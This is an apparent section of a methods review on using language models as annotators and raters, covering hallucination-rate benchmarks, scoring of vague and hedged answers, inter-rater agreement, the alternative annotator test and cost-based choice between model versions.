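Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions with open answers, and models must answer without tools such as web search. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it could not answer correctly. The October figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

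| Model | Month in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The test measures how well a model recalls facts, not how well it compares texts it is given. A model that rates two sentences can read both, so these figures do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gives false reasons for 59% of its ratings. The figures are more relevant when a model writes an answer from memory or adds background to a short text.

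A model that guesses often can also answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, ten points more than Gemini 4 Argon, but it also guessed more often on the rest. Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions, so about 93% of its definite answers were right.

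Artificial Analysis also gives each model a combined score, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both Gemini models' scores match the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If the same is true for Claude Opus 5.5, it answered about 65% of questions correctly and 17% wrongly. It would then have answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but only about 79% of its definite answers would be right.

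A model with a low guessing rate can still be wrong often when it gives a definite answer. On the original version of the test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a guessing rate of 26%. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined far more often, but by the same arithmetic, about 42% of its definite answers were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's.

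Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and, later the same day, 2%. Artificial Analysis reports 50% for the same model. It calculates its rate only over questions the model did not answer correctly, so the result will be much higher than a rate calculated over all answers.

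In a comparison now useful only as history, *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 20 influential articles on each of 25 topics in psychology. Of the references the models presented as real, 36.0% of GPT-3.5's and 5.4% of GPT-4's were invented. Much of the improvement came from warnings that a reference might be fictional, which GPT-4 gave for 84% of its invented references and GPT-3.5 for 12%. If the references with warnings are included, the invented shares are 39% for GPT-3.5 and 23% for GPT-4.

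### Do reasons and quotations help?

Many researchers ask the model to justify each rating, partly in the hope that it will invent less. Zhang and colleagues call the justifications in their study a "self-check mechanism to reduce hallucinations", but none of their main experiments compares ratings with and without justifications, so they are assuming the benefit. In the word-pair study by Xiao and colleagues, having the model give its reasons before its scores improved agreement with human ratings, but that result doesn't show whether the reasons were true.

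Asking a model for reasons may also increase the number of invented details, because it can invent something in the reasons it gives. For the two guitar sentences, the answer "4, because both men are playing" contains a false statement that a 4 alone would not.

Lehr and colleagues found that the models had invented 62% of the incomplete references, such as those without a year or page numbers, compared with 14% of the complete ones. The prompt always asked simply for a citation, and the models varied in how much detail they supplied. They may have given fuller references for articles that appeared often in their training data. To find out whether asking for complete references reduces invention, researchers would have to ask for them in a random half of the prompts.

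Quotations are easier to check than reasons because a program can search the texts for the quoted words. To support the claim that both men are playing, the model would have to invent a quotation from the first sentence, and the search would not find it. This check catches made-up quotations whether or not asking for quotations makes the model invent less.

The search doesn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the rating. The model could quote "with a guitar" correctly and still conclude that the man is playing. The search also can't confirm that something is missing from a text, since there is nothing to quote, and it doesn't cover background facts such as the location of St Anne's. Prompting the model to list separately any fact it used that neither text states would let a person look those facts up, though the model may omit some.

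## When are answers vague or beside the question, and how should they be scored?

A vague answer is too general to check, and a mismatched answer responds to something other than the question. Both can be true, and a single similarity score can rank both above a correct answer that is worded differently. Rating correctness, specificity and relevance separately shows what is wrong with an answer, though there is little evidence that it makes human raters agree more.

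### One question and four answers

Suppose a model reads the sentence "In May the museum moved its paintings from the basement to the top floor because the basement had flooded." The question is why the museum moved the paintings, and the reference answer is "The basement had flooded." The table shows the word-overlap scores of four possible answers, measured by the cosine used as the STS baseline.

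| Answer | Kind of answer | Word-overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| "Water got in downstairs" | Correct, in other words | 0 |
| "They had been in the basement" | Mismatched | 3/√24 = 0.61 |
| "The basement had a problem" | Vague | 3/√20 = 0.67 |
| "The basement had burned" | False | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The only answer a researcher could use gets the lowest score, and the false one gets the highest. A good embedding model would probably place "Water got in downstairs" much closer to the reference, but a researcher could not tell from a middling cosine similarity which fault an answer has. Human closeness ratings have the same limit. On the 0 to 5 scale, a person could reasonably give each of the last three answers a 2, because each shares a detail with the reference without being equivalent to it. Identifying the fault matters because a vague answer calls for a prompt that asks for more detail, while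 a mismatched one may call for a clearer question.

Hedged wording does not make an answer vague. "I think the basement may have flooded" gives a cause that a rater can check. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a way to test whether model raters give hedged answers lower scores. Each answer comes in confident, plain and hedged versions, and people check that the wording is natural. A rater judging only correctness should give all three the same score.

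### Four models and one questionnaire

Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, compared language models' written answers about an agent-based model with a person's. An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individuals, here shop staff and customers, each follow their own rules. Researchers can document the data behind such a simulation with a standard questionnaire. In March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3, ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini Flash 3 each read one published paper and filled in a 44-question version of the questionnaire, with at most 100 words per answer.

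The mean cosine similarity between the models' answers and the human ones was 0.497 across 39 questions. The other five questions were new and had no human answers. Scores differed little between models, with averages from 0.462 for Gemini to 0.511 for DeepSeek, but much more between questions. Answers to the request for the paper's publication details scored 0.969, while answers to "what" questions averaged 0.515 and answers to "why" questions averaged 0.420.

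Siebers and Frantz also compared the four models with one another, and had DeepSeek fill in the questionnaire eight times:

| Questions | Person and model | Two different models | DeepSeek and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.497 | 0.586 | 0.664 |
| "What" | 0.515 | 0.666 | 0.750 |
| "Why" | 0.420 | 0.474 | 0.551 |

The answer to a "what" question is usually in one passage of the paper. To answer a "why" question, the model has to connect several passages, and more than one reason may be valid. DeepSeek's answers to the same "why" question had an average cosine similarity of only 0.551 with each other, so the models' similarity of 0.420 with a person's answers should be compared with 0.551 rather than with 1.

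### Why a low cosine does not mean a wrong answer

Similarity was lowest for the question about the purpose of the simulation. The person wrote "Prediction", while DeepSeek answered "explanation and description" and quoted the paper in support. Siebers and Frantz judged DeepSeek's answer to be right. On another question, about why the researchers had not used certain data, the person and DeepSeek both replied, in different words, that the question did not apply. That question counts as a "why" question although there was nothing to explain, so the low average for "why" questions is not due only to the difficulty of giving reasons.

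Some low scores may come from the way the questions were worded. One asked how data had affected the way each part of the simulation was built, then added in brackets that this meant explaining the choice of data. The person explained the choice of data, while DeepSeek explained why the simulation used a particular statistical distribution. Each answer fits one half of the question and looks mismatched to a reader who has the other half in mind.

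Siebers and Frantz attribute most of the low scores to style, since the human answers were shorter and less formal. This is plausible, but they did not rate the correctness of every answer, so they cannot say how much of the difference is style. Some of the difference is in content, as when the person listed other models among the simulation's inputs, while DeepSeek and Claude both said there were none.

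The study also has only one human respondent and one paper. Two people who filled in the questionnaire independently might score no higher than 0.5 against each other, but testing this would require a second human report. Siebers co-wrote the simulation paper, the reporting standard and the new study. Because the human report came with the standard, it may draw on knowledge that is not in the paper, and a model that read only the paper could not match those answers.

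Siebers and Frantz call any cosine similarity below 0.6 low, and 34 of the 39 questions seem to fall below that cut-off, though the paper gives the share as 77.3% in one place and 43 of 44 in another. The cut-off has no fixed meaning because the size of a cosine depends on how the texts are turned into vectors.

### Is a hedged answer half right?

When people score answers by hand, they need a rule for hedged ones, and the rule can determine who scores higher. In *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024) tested GPT-4, now long superseded, on 11 short stories with eight yes-or-no questions each. It answered 82 of the 88 questions correctly and none wrongly. For the other six, it replied that the story did not specify or mention the answer. Shultz and colleagues scored these replies first as half right and then as wrong. The last row of the table adds a third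 rule, which leaves them out.

| Score for a hedged answer | GPT-4, all questions | People, all questions | GPT-4, implied answers | People, implied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half right | 96.6% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| Wrong | 93.2% | 93.1% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Left out | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 90.5% |

Over all the questions, GPT-4 is either 3.5 points ahead of people or level with them, depending on how its hedged answers are scored. Neither result is significantly different from people's. The scoring rule matters more for questions whose answers the story only implies, because all six hedged answers were to these. The paper reports results for these questions only with half credit for hedges, which puts GPT-4 ahead. Counting the hedges as wrong gives it 38 correct answers out of 44, which puts it behind, though this difference could also be due to chance.

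Half credit is easy to defend for a yes-or-no question, because a coin toss would earn half a point on average. The people in the comparison apparently always answered yes or no, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses. For an open question such as the one about the museum, a blind guess would earn almost nothing. With half credit, a model would score higher on average by hedging than by answering whenever its best answer had less than a 50% chance of being right. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results and report the number of hedged answers, so that readers can apply a different rule.

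### Three ratings instead of one

A rating scheme for written answers can score separately the faults that a closeness rating combines. In the example below, correctness applies only to what the answer states, specificity is how much detail it gives, and relevance is whether it addresses the question.

| Score | Correctness | Specificity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement is true | As much detail as the reference | Answers the whole question |
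| 4 | One minor error | One minor detail is missing | Answers it, with some unneeded material |
| 3 | The main point is true, but an important detail is false | The main point is there, but an important detail is missing | Answers part of it |
| 2 | The main point is false, but some details are true | Only a general hint of the main point | Answers a neighbouring question |
| 1 | Nothing in it is true | Would fit almost any case | Has nothing to do with it |

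Raters also need a separate code for refusals and for answers that state nothing they can check. The four museum answers might get these ratings:

| Answer | Correctness | Specificity | Relevance | Closeness to the reference, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water got in downstairs" | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| "They had been in the basement" | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| "The basement had a problem" | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
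| "The basement had burned" | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Averaging the three ratings would again hide the difference between the mismatched answer and the vague one, since both would get 4. Setting a minimum for each rating works better. If the minimum is 4, only "Water got in downstairs" passes.

A single closeness rating, though, takes less time, and researchers can compare it directly with a cosine or with STS data. People can also give one without knowing the question, which they would need to judge relevance. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) combines the two approaches. People rated short descriptions of computer code from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and similarity to a reference. Researchers can use such data to check which quality the similarity rating follows most closely.

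### Do separate ratings make people agree more?

A direct test would compare agreement among people who give each answer one closeness rating with agreement among people who give it three separate ratings. The available evidence is less direct.

In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions for correctness, relevance and disclosure of risks, with three physicians rating each answer. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, so the experiment tests the effect of rating smaller units of text rather than separate qualities. The figures are kappas. Where there are two, they come from two ways of combining the sentence ratings.

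| Quality | Whole answer | One sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Disclosure of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

A physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge, but often needs the rest of the answer to see why the sentence is there. Part of the gain for correctness may be an artefact, because this version of kappa assumes that chance agreement is the same however often raters use each category. Kappa is therefore high when nearly every rating is "correct", as was the case here.

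The same experiment suggests that raters do not always judge the qualities separately. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged single sentences, while GPT-4's scores rose only from 0.92 to 0.98. The physicians' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked them down on correctness for being brief. The study did not include a separate specificity rating, which would have let raters record missing detail.

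Other studies show that agreement depends heavily on the quality being rated. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings of 1,163 descriptions of computer code. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for adequacy of content, 0.52 for conciseness and 0.50 for fluency. *ICLE++* (2026), a study of student essays, found an alpha of 0.755 for a single rating of overall quality, which matches the best of these. The texts are different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that splitting a rating into separate qualities raises agreement by itself.

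It can also leave agreement very low. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people rated evidence and justifications for correctness, coherence and completeness, six ratings in all. Alpha averaged 0.157, although the raters differed by only 0.84 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the scores were close together, which lowers alpha even when raters nearly agree.

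Raters also disagree when the points on a rating scale are not clearly defined. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected separate ratings of correctness and completeness, with written reasons. Agreement on completeness was low (kappa = 0.328). Some raters noticed that an answer left out the risk of Sherpas not returning, but disagreed about whether the omission was major or minor.

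Wadhwa and colleagues then had GPT-4 convert each label and its reason into a score from 0 to 100, using a rubric that deducted 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one. The average correlation between raters hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.32. Because the raters had chosen their labels before the rubric was applied, the result does not show whether clearer anchors would have helped them choose. The essay raters thought clearer anchors would help, and asked for more scored examples and a description of every half point.

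### Is a middle rating a vague answer?

A model that is unsure how similar two sentences are can rate them 2 or 3, which is never more than three points off on the 0 to 5 scale. If it does this whenever it is unsure, its middle ratings carry as little information as a vague answer like "The basement had a problem". But unlike a vague answer, a 3 can be checked against human ratings, because it is defined to mean that the sentences are roughly equivalent but differ in something important.

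The best evidence that models avoid extreme scores comes from images. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 597 clock drawings, a test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. All four used the ends of the scale too rarely, tending to give a 1 instead of a 0 and a 4 instead of a 5. GPT-5's score was within one point of the reference for 92% of drawings, so measuring accuracy within one point hides the problem. Showing GPT-5 a set of 30 scored examples did not remove the tendency. If a model did the same when rating similarity, a researcher who kept only pairs rated 5 would miss many true paraphrases.

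However, a model that avoids the ends of a scale does not necessarily choose the middle, and ratings of written answers often lean towards the top. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a model gave 5% of answers the middle of five correctness ratings and 79% the highest, while people gave 11% the middle rating and 61% the highest. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that models' ratings bunch near the top of the scale. Similarity scores also cluster at the boundaries between described bands, which is another reason not to read every middling score as doubt.

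The options in the prompt also affect how often a model stays neutral. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested GPT-4o on questions without a consensus answer. The model seldom stayed neutral in open replies, but it did so more often when the prompt offered neutrality as an option.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites survey research in which people also used the middle category in more than one way, choosing it both for moderate agreement and for being undecided. An option to decline should therefore be separate from the middle category. *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) puts opinions on a line from −1 to 1, with neutral at 0, and places refusals half a unit off the line, so that they are equally far from both extremes but don't count as neutral. For similarity ratings, recording a refusal as missing rather than as 2.5 is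 enough.

### Telling a model's hedging from human disagreement

A middling average human rating can also come from very different opinions, as with the grated carrot. In a larger set of Chinese sentence pairs, Wang and colleagues found a clear second group of opinions in about 11% of the disputed pairs they tested. Most disputed pairs had a single broad spread of ratings.

*Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2023) found the same pattern in ratings of English words. Twenty-five people rated each word from 1 to 5 for how concrete it is. They largely agreed about words at the ends of the scale and disagreed about those in the middle.

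Several human ratings per pair are therefore necessary to interpret a model's 3:

| Human ratings | Model's rating | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | The model is right |
| 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | The model matches the average, whether or not it recognised the ambiguity |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | The model misread the pair or hedged |

The middle row gives a hedging model an unearned advantage. Its error against the average is 0, while four of the five people are two points off that average. He et al. found a related problem when they looked only at items on which human raters disagreed. GPT-4 Turbo seemed to judge the content of disputed code descriptions better than people did, but a person put in the model's place showed the same apparent advantage. Selecting items on which the other raters disagree lowers those raters' scores, whether the newcomer is a model or a person.

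The probabilities that a model assigns to each rating may indicate real ambiguity, but only weakly. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the spread of those probabilities with the spread of human ratings for 1,000 chatbot replies. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence, 0.24 for helpfulness, and close to zero for complexity and verbosity. Asking the model to reason first made its probabilities more concentrated, so high confidence in a rating after reasoning is not evidence that people would agree on that rating.

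Disagreement between models may be more useful. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 models disagreed much more on texts that also divided people, though their task was yes-or-no classification. For similarity, a researcher can test for hedging by including pairs that all human raters scored 0 or all scored 5. If a model often gives these pairs a 2 or a 3, its scores don't reflect human uncertainty, because the raters agreed.

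## How should one choose between model versions?

The safest way to choose is to have each version rate the same sample of the project's own items and compare its ratings with those of several people. A newer version does not always agree more closely with people, and one that does well on one task may do badly on another. The choice also depends on how much a refusal, a vague answer or an invented detail would harm the project.

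### Newer versions are not always closer to people

Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language*, had OpenAI models decide whether Reddit comments and titles attack a person or group, and compared the answers with the majority label of three experts on 248 texts. With the same prompt, kappa was 0.65 for GPT-4 and 0.54 for its successor, GPT-4o.

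| Result | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 120 | 95 |
| Attacks missed | 16 | 41 |
| Other texts wrongly called attacks | 27 | 16 |
| Other texts correctly passed | 85 | 96 |
| Exact accuracy | 83% | 77% |

When the researchers went back to GPT-4, all four counts returned to their earlier values, so the change of model probably caused the drop. But they ran each model only once per setting, and the difference could be partly due to the choice of texts. GPT-4o labelled 36 fewer texts as attacks, so at least 36 answers changed, and the number of correct answers fell by 14. By the usual test for paired yes-or-no answers, that fall is statistically significant if no more than about 50 answers changed, but the published counts don't show how many did.

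Barbarestani and colleagues had refined the prompt using GPT-4 and the same 248 texts, which gave GPT-4 an advantage. GPT-4o might have done better with a prompt refined for it. GPT-4o also made fewer false accusations, which a moderator might care about more than missed attacks.

Barbarestani and colleagues show that an upgrade can lower a model's agreement with people, and they recommend validating a model again after every upgrade. Their task was to label single texts, so the study doesn't show that GPT-4o is worse at rating similarity.

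In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to compose conversations, such as one in which an assistant helps a customer with a printer. Models wrote the next reply, and five people rated how closely it matched the writer's own in content and style. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o. In 60 turns on which the two models' scores differed, the researchers found that GPT-4o tended to be wordier and less engaging.

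The rating instructions may have produced part of this result. They limited the content score to 3 out of 5 for a reply that contained everything in the writer's reply but was wordier or more detailed. In the printer conversation, one model gave much the same directions as the writer at greater length. A rater gave the model's reply 3 for content and the lowest score for style but still called it reasonable, so a low score doesn't mean that a reply was unhelpful.

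GPT-5 scored higher than both older models, so the study doesn't show that newer versions are generally worse. Its results don't show how well GPT-4o rates similarity, but they matter to researchers who have models write answers. If the reference answers are short, asking for short answers may help more than changing the version. Training can also help. A version of Llama 3.1 that Subasic and colleagues trained on other conversations from the same project scored about 40% higher than the untrained older models, close to GPT-5.

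### Why a result on one task does not transfer

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with people on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 data sets with more than 70,000 items. The models usually got the same instructions as the human raters. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model. The first four rows are kappas and the last three are Spearman correlations.

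| What the annotator judges | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, ordinary examples | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Following instructions, misleading examples | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Translations from English to German, 2020 data | 0.63 | 0.51 |
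| Translations from English to German, 2023 data | 0.22 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o's average kappa over all tasks of this kind was 0.28, which would be a poor prediction for most of these rows. Rating translations is probably the closest task to rating similarity, because a good translation keeps the meaning of the original. But GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.63 on one set of English-to-German translations and 0.22 on another, so a result may not hold for new data even when the task and language pair are the same.

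Some of the low figures may reflect refusals. Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random rating whenever a model gave no usable answer, which happened most often on questions of safety and toxicity. The models are also old now, but a 2026 study described below found that newer ones still vary widely between tasks.

Subasic and colleagues' data show the same problem for similarity itself. People rated how similar two replies were in content, using the same instructions for the writers' conversations and for Topical-Chat, an older collection of conversations between people. The table shows how well two automatic methods correlated with those ratings.

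| Method | Writers' conversations | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine from an embedding model | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Language model asked whether the content is the same, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.57 |

A researcher who chose a method using either collection would have made the wrong choice for the other.

Agreement with human ratings also depends on the kind of text and the kind of rater. In JUDGE-BENCH, models agreed more closely with people about human-written text than about machine-written text. On numbered scales, they also agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. A test sample should therefore contain the texts the researcher plans to use, rated by the kind of people the model would replace.

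### The alternative annotator test

A correlation or kappa doesn't say whether a model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It asks whether the model agrees with a group of people about as well as a member of the group does:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, measure how close the model's rating is to the ratings of the remaining people, and do the same for the person left out.
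3. Calculate the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share, after subtracting an allowance for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for each person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For numerical ratings, the distance between a rating x and the ratings h of the remaining people is:

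distance = √(average of (x − h)²)

Suppose three people rate a sentence pair 2, 3 and 3, and the model rates it 3. Leaving out the first person puts the model at a distance of 0 from the other two and that person at a distance of 1, so the model is closer. Leaving out either of the others gives a tie, because the model and that person gave the same rating. A tie counts towards both shares.

To win against a person, the model has to satisfy this condition by a statistically significant margin:

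model's share > person's share − ε

Here ε is the allowance. The test statistic is:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

For each of the n items, d is 1 if the person is closer, −1 if the model is closer, and 0 if they tie. The mean of these values is d̄, and their standard deviation is s.

Suppose that on 100 pairs the model is closer on 30, the person is closer on 25, and they tie on 45. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 75% and the person's is 70%, so d̄ = −0.05. The standard deviation is 0.74. With ε = 0.1, t = −0.15/0.074, or about −2.0, and the p-value is 0.023. The test also corrects for multiple comparisons by lowering the p-value needed for each win. With three people and the same result for each, the threshold is about 0.027, so the model wins all three comparisons and passes.

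### How much the allowance matters

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money and effort.

The choice of ε can decide the result. In the example above, the model would fail with ε = 0, because t would be only −0.67. With ε = 0.2, even a slightly worse model would pass. If the person were closer on 30 pairs and the model on 25, d̄ would be 0.05 and t would again be about −2.0. Passing the test therefore means that any disadvantage of the model is probably smaller than the researcher was willing to accept, not that the model is as good as a person.

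Calderon and colleagues used four models to study the allowance, ε. The models failed on all but one data set when ε was below 0.05 and passed on nearly all when it was above 0.3. Researchers should choose ε before seeing the results, explain the choice, and report whether a different value would have changed the answer.

### How much data it needs

The test needs at least three people, because with two it shows only which of them the model resembles more. It also needs at least 30 items per person for the t-test to be reliable. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items, but with ε = 0.1, models usually needed 100 to 150 to pass.

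If only the order of the pairs matters, the researcher can use a variant that replaces each annotator's ratings with ranks. If there is one trusted expert, another variant tests whether the model agrees with that expert more closely than less qualified people do.

The number of wins is too crude for choosing between two versions, because with three people the share of wins can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing the share of items on which each version is at least as close to the group as a given person is, averaged over all the people. In the example, this average is 75%.

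### Weaknesses of the test

The test is easier to pass when the human raters are careless, because a model may outperform them without being reliable. A paper that reports a pass should also report how well the raters agreed with each other.

A model can also score well by giving nearly every item the same rating. In one data set, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave the top score about as often. On 87% of items, its rating was at least as close to the experts' ratings as an expert's was, compared with about 45% for the other models. Yet across all four qualities in that data set, its ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. The same could happen with sentence pairs if nearly all of them are unrelated and a model nearly always answers 0. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare ratings.

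This test also unfairly favors middle ratings on pairs that people disagree about. If four people rate a pair 1, 1, 5 and 5, and the model rates it 3, the model's distance from any three of them is 2.0, while the fourth person's distance from those three is about 3.3. A researcher who wants to preserve differences of opinion needs a different test.

Finally, each person has to rate many items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people who rated only ten pairs each, found the number of wins uninformative, and reported the average share instead.

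### A test for scattered ratings

Crowd workers often rate only a few items before they leave, and many data sets don't record who gave which rating. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for such data. Its authors include all three researchers behind the older test. Eleven of the 20 data sets used in the paper did not meet the older tests' requirements.

A program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings, replaces one rating per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times. The model passes if alpha stays above the following limit in at least 95% of the samples:

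human alpha − 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The test allows a larger loss when people agree less. The limit is 0.56 if the human alpha is 0.60, and 0.12 if the human alpha is 0.20. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass if the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

One study tested 18 models on text, images, sound and video. If a model is counted as successful when it passed with any of the prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 data sets, GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Results depended heavily on the task. All the models that handle text passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly with each other.

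On some tasks, a higher version number did not mean closer agreement with human ratings. When people rated the quality of prompts, their agreement (alpha) was 0.37. Replacing one of the three human ratings with one from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite raised alpha to 0.43, while using Gemini 3.7 Flash instead lowered it to 0.36. None of the 20 tasks is the standard rating of sentence pairs, so these results can't be used to choose a model for that task.

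One data set, a collection of small pictures, had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test gave the right answer. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Models that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100 to pass.

### Choosing from many candidates

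If a researcher tries enough model versions and prompts, one may pass the alternative annotator test by luck. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), models graded students' answers in economics and medicine using 103 criteria. Only 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed the test, but 90 of the criteria had at least one combination that passed.

That is about 56 combinations per criterion. If all 56 were unsuitable, each had a 5% chance of passing, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁶, or about 94%. The true chance is lower because similar models and prompts tend to pass or fail together. Still, the 90 criteria are better evidence of which combinations to test again than of which are ready for use.

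The second test should use items that played no part in the choice. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning by language models, used one set of 21 human-labelled examples to compare models and prompts and another set of 86 for the final check. It also dropped two labels on which agreement with people was too low. A set of 21 is small for choosing between models or prompts that perform similarly, but if luck helped one get chosen, that luck won't inflate its score on the separate set.

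Trying many versions is even riskier when the researcher can see how each one affects the study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and several prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. In 94.4% of the cases where there was no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. A researcher should therefore choose the version by its agreement with human ratings, before looking at the main result.

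### What each failure costs

Suppose two versions answer the same 100 questions, and people sort the answers:

| Outcome | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 80 |
| Refused | 20 | 2 |
| Invented detail | 4 | 12 |
| Vague | 6 | 6 |

Version B has more correct answers and higher coverage, but it also invents three times as many details. Let the cost of a refusal or a vague answer be 1, which might be the time a person needs to write a new answer. Let an invented detail cost c. The total costs are:

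Version A: 20 + 6 + 4c = 26 + 4c

Version B: 2 + 6 + 12c = 8 + 12c

Version A's total penalty is 26 + 4c and Version B's is 8 + 12c, so Version A's is lower when c is greater than 2.25. If c is 1, the penalties are 30 for Version A and 20 for Version B. If c is 10, they are 66 and 128.

The value of c depends mainly on whether people check the answers. If a person compares every answer with its source and catches every invented detail, an invented detail is only slightly worse than a refusal, because the person only has to replace the answer. Version B is then the better choice. If the answers go straight into a published data set, c might be 20 or 100, and Version A is better.

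Checkers rarely catch every invented detail. Suppose an invented detail causes a loss of 1 if a checker catches it and 20 if not. If checkers catch 90% of them, the average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, so Version A still has the lower overall loss. If they catch 95%, the average loss is 1.95, and Version B has the lower overall loss. The two versions are equal when checkers catch about 93%.

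Checking also takes time, and Version B gives 98 answers to check, compared with 80 for Version A. If each check adds 0.2 to a version's total penalty, the two versions have equal totals when c is 1.8 rather than 2.25. Checkers would then have to catch about 96% of the invented details for Version B to be worth choosing.

With only 100 questions, the result is uncertain. Another sample might give six invented details for Version A and ten for Version B, with the same numbers of refusals and vague answers. The break-even value of c would then be 18/4, or 4.5. If a researcher's estimate of c is near the break-even value, the sample is too small to choose between the versions.

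If a researcher uses only the similarity rating, an invented detail in the model's stated reason may do no harm as long as the rating is right. The size of the error in the rating is then a better measure of harm. A researcher who removes duplicates, for example, could give one weight to each pair wrongly removed and another to each pair wrongly kept.

### Sending uncertain items to people

A researcher can have a model rate most of the items and have people rate those that it refuses or probably gets wrong. Disagreement between two versions, or between repeated runs of one version, can help identify likely errors.

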